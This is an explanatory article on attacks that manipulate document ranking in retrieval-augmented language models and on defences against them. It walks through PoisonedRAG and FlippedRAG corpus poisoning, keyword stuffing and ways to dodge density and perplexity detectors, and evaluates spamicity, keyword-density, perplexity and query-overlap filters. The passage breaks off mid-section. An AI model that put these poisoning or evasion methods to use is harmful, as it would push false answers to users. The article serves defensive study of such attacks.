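# Defences against ranking manipulation of retrieval-augmented language models

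## How documents are ranked for a language model, and how the ranking is manipulated

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches documents for a question and passes them to a language model, which writes the answer. A language model by itself can draw only on its training data, which stops at some date and has gaps. With retrieval, it can also use a company's files, a medical library or the open web. Chatbots that search the web use RAG, as does Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results.

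The model reads only a few documents out of what may be millions. Whoever gets a document into those few can influence the answer, and anyone who can publish a web page can try. Site owners have long tried to manipulate ordinary web search by keyword stuffing, which means adding or repeating words that they expect people to search for, so that a page ranks higher than its content merits. In RAG systems, one family of defences looks for keyword stuffing, and another looks for documents that score as relevant to a query although their content does not answer it. The manipulation that each can detect depends on how the ranking score is calculated.

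### From query to answer

Before a health chatbot can answer a query such as "zinc for a cold", its operator builds an index, using software that splits the collected texts into passages (called documents here) and stores the word counts or vectors needed to score each one. When the query arrives, the retriever scores the documents against it and returns the best ones. A reranker, a model that is more accurate than the retriever but too slow to run over the whole index, may then reorder this short list. The language model receives the query and the k highest-ranked documents, known as the top-k, and writes its answer from them.

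A RAG system passes only a small fraction of its indexed texts to the language model. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, studied how planted texts change a RAG system's answers. Their default index held 2,681,468 texts from Wikipedia, of which five reached the model. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, measured the retrieval step alone. On SciFact, a test collection of 5,183 scientific documents, one of their retrievers kept 50 candidates and then took the top ten.

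### Scoring by shared words

The older family of retrievers ranks documents by counting words. In *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework* (Robertson and Zaragoza, 2009), a document's score is a sum of weights, one for each query term that the document contains. Word order does not affect the score. The derivation assumes that words outside the query carry no evidence about relevance, so a paragraph on an unrelated subject can lower a document's score only by making the document longer.

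The simplest common weight is TF-IDF. *Lecture 4* of a Texas A&M University course on search (Zhang, 2025) defines it as the number of times a term occurs in the document multiplied by the logarithm of N/df, where N is the number of documents in the collection and df is the number that contain the term. The logarithm, called the term's inverse document frequency (IDF), makes a rare word count for more than a common one. Robertson traces the idea to a 1972 paper by Karen Spärck Jones.

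Suppose the health index holds 10,000 documents, "zinc" occurs in 100 of them and "cold" in 1,000, and the retriever ignores "for" and "a". With logarithms to base 10, "zinc" weighs 2 and "cold" weighs 1. A report on a trial of zinc lozenges contains "zinc" twice and "cold" once, so it scores 5. An article on winter weather contains "cold" four times and scores 4. The trial report ranks higher with fewer matching words because "zinc" is rarer than "cold".

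Rarity is only a proxy for importance, though. In *High IDF doesn't always mean relevant search*, softwaredoug (2026) describes a medical collection that mostly uses "myocardial infarction". "Heart attack" is rare there and so gets a high weight, even though a layperson who searches for it has a quite general question.

TF-IDF has an obvious weakness: every repetition adds as much as the one before. BM25, another widely used word-based formula, corrects this. Stanford NLP's *Okapi BM25* gives the weight of a term t in a document d as

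$$\log\frac{N}{df_t}\times\frac{(k_1+1)\,tf}{k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{L_d}{L_{ave}}\right)+tf}$$

Here tf is the number of times the term occurs in the document, L_d the document's length and L_ave the average length in the collection. The constant k₁ controls how quickly the score levels off as tf grows, and b controls how strongly the formula favours short documents. Common settings are k₁ between 1.2 and 2, and b = 0.75. The table applies both formulas to the two documents above and to two manipulated ones, with k₁ = 1.2 and an average length of 100 words.

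| Document | Length | "zinc" | "cold" | TF-IDF | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on zinc lozenges | 100 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3.75 |
| Article on winter weather | 100 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1.69 |
| Advertisement stuffed with both words | 100 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 5.89 |
| The two query words and nothing else | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5.01 |

BM25 shrinks the advertisement's lead, and more repetition would hardly help the advertisement, since no document can score above 6.6 on this query. But a manipulator does not need high repetition to beat BM25. The document in the last row contains only the two words of the query, each used once, and it still outranks the honest report because BM25 gives matches more weight in shorter documents.

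### Scoring by meaning

A word-based retriever gives no credit to a document that expresses the query's meaning in different words. The usual remedy is embedding similarity. An encoder, a neural network trained for the purpose, turns each text into a list of numbers, called its embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, describe the standard arrangement, in which the encoder converts the query and every document, a similarity function scores each query-document pair, and the retriever returns the k highest-scoring documents. The function is commonly the dot product, which multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results, or the cosine, which is the dot product after scaling both embeddings to vectors of length 1.

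Real embeddings have hundreds of positions, but this example uses two. Suppose the query "zinc for a cold" has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), the document "Mineral lozenges ended rhinovirus symptoms a day sooner" has (0.6, 0.8), and the article on winter weather has (0.96, −0.28). Their cosines with the query are 0.96 and 0.60, so the lozenge document ranks first. BM25 would have given it a score of zero, since it contains neither "zinc" nor "cold".

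Many systems, called hybrid retrievers, run both kinds of scoring and merge the results. Sung and colleagues merged theirs by reciprocal rank fusion, which ignores the raw scores and gives each document 1/(60 + rank) for its place in each list. Their second list came from latent semantic analysis (LSA), an older technique that derives vectors from how words occur together. They repeated the main test with BGE-small, a small modern encoder.

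### What the attacker can do

The usual threat model gives the attacker limited powers. Sung and colleagues assume an attacker who can publish documents that the system will index, but who cannot change the query, the other documents, the retriever's parameters or k, the number of documents retrieved. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, also assume that the attacker cannot change the query, and class tampering with it as a different sort of attack. Editing an existing document counts as publishing, and Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that attackers could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. The attacker may want the system to give a particular false answer or to refuse to answer.

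Papers differ more in what they assume the attacker knows. Zou and colleagues consider a black-box setting, where the attacker can neither inspect nor query the retriever, and a white-box setting, where the attacker has its parameters. The white-box setting is realistic when the operator uses a publicly available model. Nearly all of this work also assumes that the attacker knows the query. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, object that a real manipulator more often wants a claim such as "product X is worth buying" to surface across many questions that nobody can list beforehand. They consider that case harder for the attacker and closer to actual deployment, and found few attacks and almost no defences that address it.

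### Copying, optimising and persuading

A planted document succeeds only if it ranks in the top-k retrieved documents and then changes the model's answer. Zou and colleagues call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. Kinds of manipulation differ in which condition they help meet.

Copying a query's words into a document can make the document more likely to be retrieved. The black-box version of PoisonedRAG relies on the observation that "the target question Q is most similar to itself". This always holds when one encoder handles both queries and documents and the score is cosine similarity, because identical texts then score 1, the maximum. With separate encoders, or with the dot product that Zou and colleagues used by default, it is only a rule of thumb, but their experiments support it. Keyword stuffing is a looser form of this copying. *From Association to Causation*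 (2026) describes a small test collection, built around eight themes, in which stuffed documents had a mean rank of 2.00, ahead of the documents that held the answers, at 2.88. The paper used the collection to demonstrate a proposed fix, so the result shows that stuffing can work but not how often it does.

An attacker can also get a document retrieved by adjusting its wording until the retriever scores it higher for the target query. The adjusted text need not resemble the query to a human reader. This method requires access to the retriever or a good imitation of it. In *FlippedRAG*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a stand-in model to approximate a hidden retriever, optimised short additions against it, and attached them to documents that already argued one side of a controversial question. This shifted the opinions in the system's answers towards the chosen side by 50% on average.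 *FlippedRAG* compares the approach to black-hat search engine optimisation.

Persuasive text is meant to make the language model generate the attacker's answer. It can be a fluent false statement of fact or an instruction to the model, known as indirect prompt injection. Zou and colleagues tested persuasive text and the text used to get a document retrieved, separately and together. They planted five texts per question and retrieved the top five results, so their F1 score equals the share of those results that were planted. The other columns give the share of questions for which the model, Google's PaLM 2, produced the attacker's answer on the Natural Questions (NQ) and HotpotQA question sets.

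| Planted text | NQ: places taken | NQ: attacker's answer | HotpotQA: places taken | HotpotQA: attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 1.0 | 3% | 1.0 | 6% |
| Optimised strings of characters | 0.99 | 1% | 1.0 | 1% |
| Persuasive text alone | 0.48 | 69% | 0.99 | 100% |
| The question plus persuasive text | 0.96 | 97% | 1.0 | 99% |

On NQ, copies of the question filled all five places but almost never produced the false answer, since a question does not contain one. Persuasive text alone took only half the places, and adding the question brought it nearly all of them. The HotpotQA results are more troubling for a defender. There, persuasive text ranked at the top without the question because it was about the right subject, so a detector that looks for copied queries would have found nothing.

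These success rates are from 2024, and later measurements are lower. When Zhang and colleagues reran the black-box attack on NQ, it produced the attacker's answer for 62% of questions, although the planted texts took the same share of places as before, 0.96. The difference therefore arises after retrieval, in the language model or in the grading of answers. Correct texts also protect against the attack by competing for places in the top-k. When Zhang and colleagues added more of them on each question to the index, the planted texts' share of places fell to 0.48 and the attack's success rate to 11%.

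### A hot-dog-eating champion

In early 2026 the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain tested ranking manipulation on a topic with little competition. He told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that he had posted an article on his personal website titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", in which he invented a contest in South Dakota and ranked himself first. Within 24 hours Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim. The Donut's *It's surprisingly easy to 'hack' the leading AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the work took about 20 minutes and that Anthropic's Claude reportedly did not repeat the claim.

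Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* observed that almost nobody had ever searched for the article's subject, so the article had little to outrank. BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* calls queries with few reliable sources "data voids", and reports Google's figure that about 15% of searches in 2025 were entirely new. A Business Insider reporter later tried to take the title from Germain with a rival article and failed. Germain guesses that this was because several pages, including his own BBC story debunking the contest, were by then repeating his version.

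Chatbots have also repeated more harmful claims. Germain found companies using the same method to shape answers about health products and personal finance, and Marketplace reported that ChatGPT recommended a researcher's invented deodorant brand over real ones.

Germain's article made a false claim in ordinary prose, under a title close to what a curious user would type. It would probably pass a stuffing test. It would probably also pass a mismatch test, because it does answer the query, though falsely. Both kinds of defence address how a document got its rank and do not check its facts.

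### Measuring attacks and defences

A detector's detection rate is the share of manipulated documents that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of ordinary documents that it wrongly flags. The false-positive rate needs to be very low because ordinary documents vastly outnumber manipulated ones. In an index with a million ordinary documents and 100 manipulated ones, a detector with a detection rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of 0.5% flags 5,100 documents, 98% of which are ordinary.

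Two more describe the ranking. nDCG@10 scores, from 0 to 1, how well the first ten results are ordered by relevance. Each result contributes its relevance grade divided by a discount that grows with its rank i, and the total is then divided by the total for the best possible order:

$$\text{nDCG@10}=\frac{1}{\text{ideal}}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{rel_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

If a query has a single relevant document and it ranks first, the score is 1. If five planted documents push it down to sixth place, the score falls to 1/log₂7, or 0.36. Sung and colleagues measured proportionally similar drops on SciFact. Five planted documents per query, each containing a copy of the query, cut BM25's average score from .662 to .255. With BGE-small, copies of the query alone cut the average from .713 to .269. In the BM25 test, 74% of queries still had a relevant document in the top ten, compared with 80% before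 the attack. The relevant documents had mostly moved down within the top ten, but a system that passes only the first five documents to the language model could still miss them.

Target exposure is the share of attacked queries whose top ten results include at least one document planted for that query. It was 100% in both of those tests. With the hybrid retriever on SciFact, one planted document per query was enough to reach 100%. Adding four more worsened the ordering, lowering nDCG@10 from .328 to .183. Target exposure does not measure whether the language model accepted the documents' claims.

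A defence can reduce exposure to zero by discarding every document, so exposure results mean little without a measure of the harm to legitimate documents. *SearchInject* (2026) reports both for a search-result filter. On BM25, the filter reduced exposure from 94.1% to 15.8% across four known families of attack. nDCG@10 on clean data fell from .6602 to .6584, and the filter's false-positive rate was 0.59%, slightly above the 0.5% limit used to set its threshold.

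## Detecting keyword stuffing

Counting words takes less computation than any other defence against ranking manipulation. A keyword-stuffed document contains the expected search terms more often than ordinary writing does, or places them closer together, and a program can measure both without understanding the text. But honest documents also repeat their terms, so a high count does not show that the writer intended to manipulate the ranking.

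### What counts as stuffing

Google's spam policies for web search define keyword stuffing as filling a page with keywords or numbers "in an attempt to manipulate rankings". The keywords often appear in a list or group, unnaturally or out of context. Google's examples include blocks of text that list the cities a page is meant to rank for, and a 58-word paragraph that uses the phrase "app store" five times.

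This definition combines a pattern in the text with a purpose behind it, and some ordinary documents have only the pattern. A glossary of cold remedies lists dozens of search terms, much as a stuffed page lists cities, but it explains each term, so it is useful to readers wherever it ranks. Google's policies allow for such cases, since their example of stuffing is a list of phone numbers "without substantial added value".

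An FAQ page is harder to distinguish from keyword stuffing. It repeats a question, often in the words that people type into a search engine, and then answers it. The black-box PoisonedRAG texts also begin with the target question and follow it with a fluent answer. Word counts can be the same for a true FAQ entry and a false planted text.

A page that sells zinc lozenges may name them in its title, description and every row of a table of pack sizes. The repetition helps shoppers find the right pack and helps the page rank, and the seller may well intend both. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a case that needs no repetition. If people search for "the best and cheapest smartphone", a language model is likely to recommend a site that claims to sell the best and cheapest smartphones, even if the claim is false. Conventional search engine optimisation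 (SEO) treats matching the wording of searches as good practice, so someone might have to check whether the claim is true before calling such a page abusive.

*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao et al., 2026) distinguishes manipulation from optimisation by intent, since both use the same techniques. A program cannot determine intent from a page, so keyword-stuffing detectors rely only on patterns in the text.

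Google's staff have avoided giving a numerical rule for keyword stuffing. Danny Sullivan, then Google's search liaison, wrote that site owners should not be paranoid about using a term a particular number of times, and that stuffing tends to mean repeating a term over and over in nonsensical patterns, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Keyword Stuffing Isn't About The Number Of Times A Word Is Repeated* (2023). His colleague John Mueller said the same year that Google is good at ignoring stuffing, and that stuffing alone would not make a page count as unhelpful, Search Engine Roundtable reported. In a 2018 post that the site reproduced, Mueller argued that a stuffed page can still have value elsewhere in its text and should not lose its place in the index for stuffing. When the detector is wrong, ignoring the extra words harms an honest writer much less than deleting the page.

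Google has also widened its general definition of spam beyond attempts to manipulate rankings to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". The policy page does not date the change, but a commercial blog post, iTechManthra's *Google Just Quietly Redefined “Spam” for the AI Search Era* (2026), discussed it as new on 20 May 2026. The entry on keyword stuffing still mentions only rankings in search results. The wider definition matters more for pages like Germain's hot-dog article, which was written to change the answers Google's AI gave and did not need unnatural repetition.

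Sites that break Google's policies may rank lower or be left out of the results. Google finds violations with automated systems and, where needed, human reviewers, but its policies include no threshold for others to copy. The policies also apply only to Google's own search, so a company that runs RAG over its own index needs its own test for keyword stuffing.

### Spamicity

One candidate comes from research on ordinary web search. Zhou, Pei and Tang (*A Spamicity Approach to Web Spam Detection*, 2008) wanted a test that a web browser could run without a copy of the web or a training set of hand-labelled spam pages. Zhou and Pei (*OSD*, 2009) built the test into a browser plug-in that shows a score for each page.

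For stuffing, the method compares a page with the most effective spam that someone could have made from the same vocabulary. It takes the page's keywords, meaning its words other than very common ones such as "the" and "for", and adds up their TF-IDF scores. It then divides by the highest total that those keywords could reach with the same number of occurrences:

$$\text{spamicity}(p)=\frac{\text{TFIDF}(p,Q)}{\text{TFIDF}_{max}(p)}$$

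In this ratio, Q stands for the set of keywords on page p, although elsewhere in both papers it stands for a user's query. Computing spamicity therefore requires no query, only the number of documents that contain each keyword. Zhou and colleagues estimated these numbers by submitting each keyword to a search engine, and the operator of a RAG system can read them from its own index.

The maximum in the denominator has a simple form. Every keyword must occur at least once, and all the remaining occurrences should go to the rarest keyword, because it earns the most per use. Suppose the page has n different keywords that occur l times in total, that keyword i occurs c_i times, and that its inverse document frequency is d_i. The ratio then becomes

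$$\text{spamicity}(p)=\frac{\sum_i c_i\,d_i}{\sum_i d_i+(l-n)\,d_{max}}$$

where d_max belongs to the rarest keyword. Zhou and colleagues leave out the logarithm and define inverse document frequency as N/df. In the health index of 10,000 documents, "zinc" therefore weighs 100 and "cold" weighs 10. If 500 documents contain "trial", it weighs 20. The table applies the formula to four pages that use only these three keywords.

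| Page | "zinc" | "trial" | "cold" | Total | Maximum | Spamicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest trial report | 3 | 3 | 4 | 400 | 830 | 0.48 |
| Advertisement that repeats "zinc" | 8 | 1 | 1 | 830 | 830 | 1.00 |
| Advertisement that repeats "cold" | 1 | 1 | 8 | 200 | 830 | 0.24 |
| Short note with no repetition | 1 | 1 | 1 | 130 | 130 | 1.00 |

In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues got the best results with a threshold of 0.65. That threshold would catch the advertisement that repeats "zinc" and pass the honest report. It would miss the advertisement that repeats "cold", which scores below the honest report because "cold" is not the page's rarest keyword. It would also flag the short note, which is already at its maximum because it repeats no keywords and so has no spare occurrences to move to the rarest one.

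Full web pages rarely avoid repeating words, so few would resemble the short note. The problem is bigger in RAG, where some indexed passages are very short. Copying the query "zinc for a cold" into the note would even lower its spamicity from 1.00 to 0.73. A bare list of different words also scores 1, which is right for a stuffed block of city names but wrong for a glossary's index of terms.

The formula also weights every keyword on the page equally as a target, although users search for some words far more than others and spammers care about those. Zhou and colleagues say this assumption weakens the measure. They point out that search engines could take the search frequencies from their query logs, which outsiders generally do not have. Spamicity can be computed without any query, but knowing what people search for would probably improve it.

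They also tried a second measure that combines six ratios. The ratio closest to ordinary stuffing is keyword redundancy, the number of keyword occurrences in the body divided by the number of different keywords. It is 1, the lowest possible value, for the short note and 3.3 for each of the other three pages, because it depends only on how much the writer repeats keywords, whichever words they are. Three more ratios apply the same division to the title, the descriptive tags in the page's code and the text of links that point to the page. The last two are the share of keywords that are invisible, for example because they match the background colour, and the share of the web address that keywords take up.

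The combined measure outperformed spamicity, and no ratio worked well alone. But the combined measure may lose much of its strength in RAG, because an operator who reduces web pages to plain text before indexing them discards the tags, links and colours. The retriever then scores white text on a white background like any other text.

Zhou and colleagues tested the measures on 8,239 British web pages from 2006. Volunteers had labelled 767 of them (9%) as spam. Pages with high scores were mostly spam, and pages with low scores were mostly normal. But the labels covered every kind of spam, so the test does not show how well either measure detects keyword stuffing. The share of spam was also far higher than an operator would expect in a collection chosen with some care.

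### Keyword density

Keyword density is the share of a text's words that are keywords, so calculating it requires choosing the keywords first. In the *FlippedRAG* experiments, Chen and colleagues used the terms of the user's query. The detector therefore needs a query, or a guess at one, to run their version of the test.

Site owners have used keyword density for years, and Chen and colleagues cite several of their conventions. One study recommends a density between 3% and 8%. Another discards any page above a set threshold. The marketing company Semrush compares a page with the top-ranking pages for the same search instead of applying one limit to every subject.

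Suppose a 100-word passage contains 4 keywords, a density of 4%. An attacker adds the target question, which has 12 words, 8 of them keywords, to the front. The text now has 12 keywords in 112 words, a density of 10.7%, which is above the recommended range. A longer document would hide the question. Adding it to a 1,000-word article with 40 keywords raises the density only from 4% to 4.7%.

A sliding window prevents this dilution. The program calculates the density of the first 20 words, moves forward a few words, calculates again, and keeps the highest value. In the example, the first window holds the 12-word question and 8 words of the passage. If the question's 8 keywords are the only ones in that window, its density is 8/20, or 40%, however long the document is. Chen and colleagues used windows of 20, 50 and 100 words and moved them 5 words at a time. With that step, at least one 20-word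 window will contain the whole 12-word question almost anywhere it appears in the text.

In Google's stuffed paragraph, 18 of the 58 words match the query "unlimited app store credit" (counting "credits" as a match), a keyword density of 31%. Its densest 20-word window reaches 40%. An honest FAQ entry with a 12-word question above a 100-word answer can reach the same peak.

A careful attacker can also lower the peak keyword density by spreading the keywords out. If the 12 keywords are scattered evenly through the 112 words, each 20-word window contains about two of them, or roughly 10%. BM25 ignores word order, so it would give the scattered version the same score. The attacker still has to write sentences in which the keywords look natural, which takes more effort than pasting in a question.

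### How planted documents scored

Chen and colleagues ran both tests on documents that argue one side of a controversial question, before and after several kinds of manipulation. The PoisonedRAG texts again combine the question with a passage that a language model wrote, but here the passage is slanted. The FlippedRAG texts contain optimised additions. PAT, an older attack, also optimises its additions but does not imitate the target's retriever. The "disinformation" texts are slanted passages that a language model wrote, without the question added. The table gives the percentage of documents that the spamicity detector flagged at three thresholds, and the average keyword density in percent.

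| Documents | Flagged at 0.3 | Flagged at 0.25 | Flagged at 0.2 | Density, whole text | Peak density, 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 67.5 | 88.8 | 98.0 | 18.39 | 52.90 |
| FlippedRAG | 2.5 | 9.0 | 24.8 | 6.35 | 13.23 |
| PAT | 1.5 | 6.6 | 19.0 | 6.16 | 13.03 |
| Disinformation | 1.3 | 4.7 | 11.6 | 5.28 | 7.67 |
| Clean | 0.3 | 2.0 | 7.2 | 4.39 | 10.01 |

The copied question in PoisonedRAG texts is easy to detect. At a threshold of 0.2, the detector flagged 98.0% of PoisonedRAG texts and 7.2% of clean ones. On average, more than half the words in the densest window of a PoisonedRAG text were keywords. Document length partly explains these results. The PoisonedRAG texts had the same keyword density in a 100-word window as over the whole text, which suggests that they were no longer than 100 words. A copied question in a long article would be harder to detect from whole-text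 density.

The detector misses most FlippedRAG texts. At a threshold of 0.2, it flagged them more than three times as often as clean documents, but still missed three quarters of them. It flagged them more often than clean documents at every other threshold too, so the paper goes too far in describing the two sets of spamicity results as barely different. The disinformation texts are even harder to detect. Their densest windows contain fewer query terms than those of clean documents, and persuasive text of this kind can reach the top-k just by being on the right subject, as the PoisonedRAG experiment on HotpotQA showed.

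The density figures in the table are averages, and Chen and colleagues do not give detection or false-positive rates, so an operator cannot tell how many honest documents a density limit would block. For spamicity, they cite Zhou and Pei but give no formula, so it is unclear whether they took the keywords from each document, as in the original method, or from the attacked question, as in their density test. An operator could run the first version when a document enters the index, but would have to wait for a query to run the second.

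An attacker who gives up copying to avoid these tests has less influence on which documents are retrieved. PoisonedRAG raised the share of the top three results that took the attacker's side by 46 or 47 percentage points, depending on the side, and FlippedRAG raised it by 37. FlippedRAG also takes much more work, because the attacker must first get the system to reveal its retrieved documents and then train an imitation retriever on them. But the two attacks had about the same effect on the final answers. Averaged over the two sides, FlippedRAG moved the answer in the attacker's direction for 58% of questions and PoisonedRAG for 62%.

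### Why most flags are false alarms

At a threshold of 0.2, the spamicity detector has a false-positive rate of 7.2%, which is far too high for an index of mostly ordinary documents. If one document in a thousand contains a copied question, the detector will almost certainly flag it, along with about 72 of the 999 clean ones. Its precision, the share of flagged documents that were manipulated, is then about 1.3%.

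Raising the threshold helps, at the price of missing more attacks.

| Threshold | Clean documents flagged per thousand | Precision, copied question | Precision, FlippedRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 72 | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| 0.25 | 20 | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 18% | 0.8% |

At 0.3, a human reviewer would check about five or six documents for each real copy of a question, a workload some operators could manage. But the detector would miss a third of the copies and nearly all of the FlippedRAG texts.

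These results depend heavily on the assumed rate of one in a thousand. Zhou and colleagues cite estimates that 10% to 15% of web pages were spam in the 2000s. If 10% of an index consisted of copied-question texts, precision at a threshold of 0.2 would be 60%. Precision also rises if the operator tests only the documents that the retriever returns for an attacked query. With five planted copies and five clean documents in the top ten, the detector would flag 4.9 copies and 0.4 clean documents on average, a precision of 93%. This assumes that highly ranked clean documents get detector scores similar to those of the clean documents in the experiment.

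More sophisticated detectors also have low precision when manipulated passages are rare. *Counter-GEO-Bench* (2026), a test set of documents that a language model rewrote to spread false claims through AI search, comes with a trained detector of 184 million parameters. On the data used to choose its threshold, the detector caught 64.6% of manipulated passages and flagged 2.6% of clean ones. Its precision was 92.0% because manipulated passages made up a large part of that data. If only one passage in a thousand were manipulated, the same two rates would give a precision of 2.4%. With a looser threshold, the detector caught 89.5% of manipulated passages but flagged 10.7% of clean ones.

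The harm from a false alarm depends on what the operator does next. Deleting the document removes a source that might have answered a question, and it can even help the attacker. *Counter-GEO-Bench* tested a general-purpose safety filter, Granite Guardian, in front of the Llama-4 model. The filter improved the outcome for 57 queries and worsened it for 74. *Counter-GEO-Bench* attributes the worse outcomes to the filter sometimes removing clean passages that contradicted the false claim, which left the model with no sign of disagreement. A stuffing detector could do the same damage if it deleted honest FAQ entries, which repeat the question but also answer it correctly.

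A milder response is to leave the document in the index and discount the suspicious words, in line with Mueller's remarks about ignoring stuffing. If the detector wrongly flags a legitimate page, the page loses some of its score but can still rank for the rest of its text. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues tested this option.

### Perplexity and language-model judges

If counting keywords is too crude, a detector might instead ask how natural the whole text is. Perplexity measures how well a language model can predict a text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the model gives each token w_i a probability based on the tokens before it, then over N tokens

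$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

The usual filter for keyword stuffing discards texts whose perplexity is above some limit. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, for example, the text has a perplexity of 20. Strings of unrelated keywords have high perplexity because they are hard to predict.

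Chen and colleagues measured perplexity with GPT-2, an early language model. FlippedRAG texts had about the same perplexity as clean documents, so measuring it helps little against them. PoisonedRAG and disinformation texts had abnormally low perplexity, probably because a language model had written most of their words. A filter that rejects only high-perplexity text would pass these texts too. An operator could add a lower limit, but it might also catch honest text drafted with a language model.

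Later work found the same weakness in other kinds of manipulation. *GEO-Bench* (2026) compared 15 ways of editing a document so that a language model ranks it higher. Some add an optimised string of characters to the end. Others edit the prose, for instance by adding quotations or statistics or adopting an authoritative tone. Every prose-editing method in the paper's detection test made the text more predictable, so the edited documents would pass a perplexity filter more easily than the originals. Li and colleagues likewise conclude that perplexity filtering gives little protection against rewrites that keep a document's facts intact.

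*GEO-Bench* also had a language model judge the texts, and it distinguished optimised strings from clean text very well. With its threshold set to flag 6% of the originals, it caught about 75% of the edits that added quotations or statistics, but only 10% of those that gave the text an authoritative tone and 31% of those that simply improved the content. The last result is hard to count as a failure, because a detector may have no reason to flag a page that a writer has made better.

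### Whether stuffing still works on AI search

Mueller wrote in 2018 that keyword stuffing was popular in the 1990s and that search engines had a lot of practice dealing with it. A company's account of its own product is weak evidence, but an outside study supports it. Pei Chen, Geng Hong and colleagues (a different group from the one behind *FlippedRAG*) examined AI search engines in *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation* (2026). According to Li and colleagues' summary, the components that find and select pages for the language model removed classical search spam, but manipulation aimed at the model itself still worked. *Counter-GEO-Bench* reports that the study attributed the removal of spam to differences in form between harmful and clean pages.

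These summaries are second-hand, and the role of stuffing remains unclear from them. Besides stuffing, classical search spam includes purchased links, hidden text and pages that show search engines different content from what visitors see. An engine could block most spam by checking links and hosting sites and still be vulnerable to a stuffed page on a reputable site.

Laboratory results that seem to contradict the study of AI search engines can also be true, because the experiments ran ranking models on test collections without a search company's spam filters. In BM25 tests by Sung and colleagues, copied queries reached the top ten for every attacked query. *Illusions of Relevance* (2025) found that retrievers and rerankers can score even random or scrambled passages as relevant when the query is inserted at the start. These experiments measured how the models alone score stuffed text, while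 the study covered search engines that combine such models with other defences.

For an operator, the source of the documents matters more than the choice of language model. A chatbot that takes its pages from a commercial search engine benefits from that engine's filtering. A company that indexes customer reviews or crawled web pages with its own software has no such protection unless it adds some. An attacker could still get a planted document to the top of that company's results by copying the user's question into it. Once the query is known, measuring how densely its words appear within a window of text would detect this with little computation.

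An attacker facing a filtered engine can gain more by rewriting a whole document than by repeating search terms. *Counter-GEO-Bench* built its attacks this way for 247 queries. It instructed the rewriting model to state the false claim in at least three places, using different words each time. A program that counts query terms can easily miss this repetition of an idea. The benchmark also discarded any rewrite whose perplexity was more than 60% above the original's or whose length had grown by more than half, so the remaining documents resemble ordinary ones.

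When Qwen-3.5 answered, these documents had an attack success score of 55.9%, counting a partly successful attack as half. Off-the-shelf safety filters lowered the score by at most 3.2 percentage points across the three models tested. The benchmark's own detector, trained on examples of manipulated and harmless rewrites, lowered the Qwen-3.5 score to 29.4%. *Counter-GEO-Bench* did not test attackers who know about the detector, and it warns that manual editing or a change of style could weaken the signal the detector relies on.

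## Rejecting documents that repeat the query

Keyword density measures how much of a document consists of the query's words. Sung and colleagues instead measured how much of the query appears in the document, and rejected documents that contained too much of it. Unlike whole-text density, this catches a copied query in a document of any length. It also rejects legitimate documents, because a good answer often contains the words of the question.

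### Query overlap

Query overlap is the share of a query's distinct terms that a document contains, with rare terms counting for more. Sung and colleagues describe the score in words. As a formula, it is

$$C(q,d)=\frac{\sum_{t\in q\cap d}\text{idf}(t)}{\sum_{t\in q}\text{idf}(t)}$$

The numerator adds the inverse document frequencies of the query terms that occur in document d. The denominator adds those of all the terms in query q, so the score ranges from 0 to 1.

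Suppose someone asks, "Does echinacea prevent sinusitis in toddlers?" Removing "does" and "in" leaves four terms: "echinacea" with a weight of 5, "sinusitis" with 4, "toddlers" with 3 and "prevent" with 1, for a total of 13.

| Document | Query terms missing | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Honest review that writes "sinus infection" | "sinusitis" | 9/13 = 0.69 |
| Honest FAQ entry titled with the same question | none | 1.00 |
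| Stuffed page that copies the question | none | 1.00 |
| Stuffed page that leaves out one common word | "prevent" | 12/13 = 0.92 |
| Stuffed page with only the two rarest terms | "toddlers", "prevent" | 9/13 = 0.69 |

The rule rejects every document whose overlap is at or above a threshold. The program goes down the retriever's list of 50 candidates, skipping rejected documents, until ten have passed or the list runs out.

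At a threshold of 0.95, the rule rejects both the copied question and the honest FAQ entry. An attacker who knows the whole question can score below the threshold by leaving out "prevent", which lowers the page's BM25 score only slightly. A threshold low enough to reject the last page in the table would also reject the honest review, since both score 0.69.

Overlap counts each term once, so the rule detects copied queries but misses the repetition that most people mean by keyword stuffing. A page that repeats "echinacea" fifty times and contains no other query term scores 0.38, while a long handbook that mentions all four terms in different chapters scores 1.0.

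### The planted documents

Sung and colleagues used 623 queries, 300 from SciFact and 323 from NFCorpus, a collection of 3,633 medical documents. Both are part of *BEIR*, a suite of retrieval tests that Thakur, Reimers and colleagues (2021) assembled. SciFact's queries are scientific claims that average 12.4 words, and each has about one relevant document. NFCorpus's queries come from a nutrition website. They average 3.3 words, and each has about 38 relevant documents.

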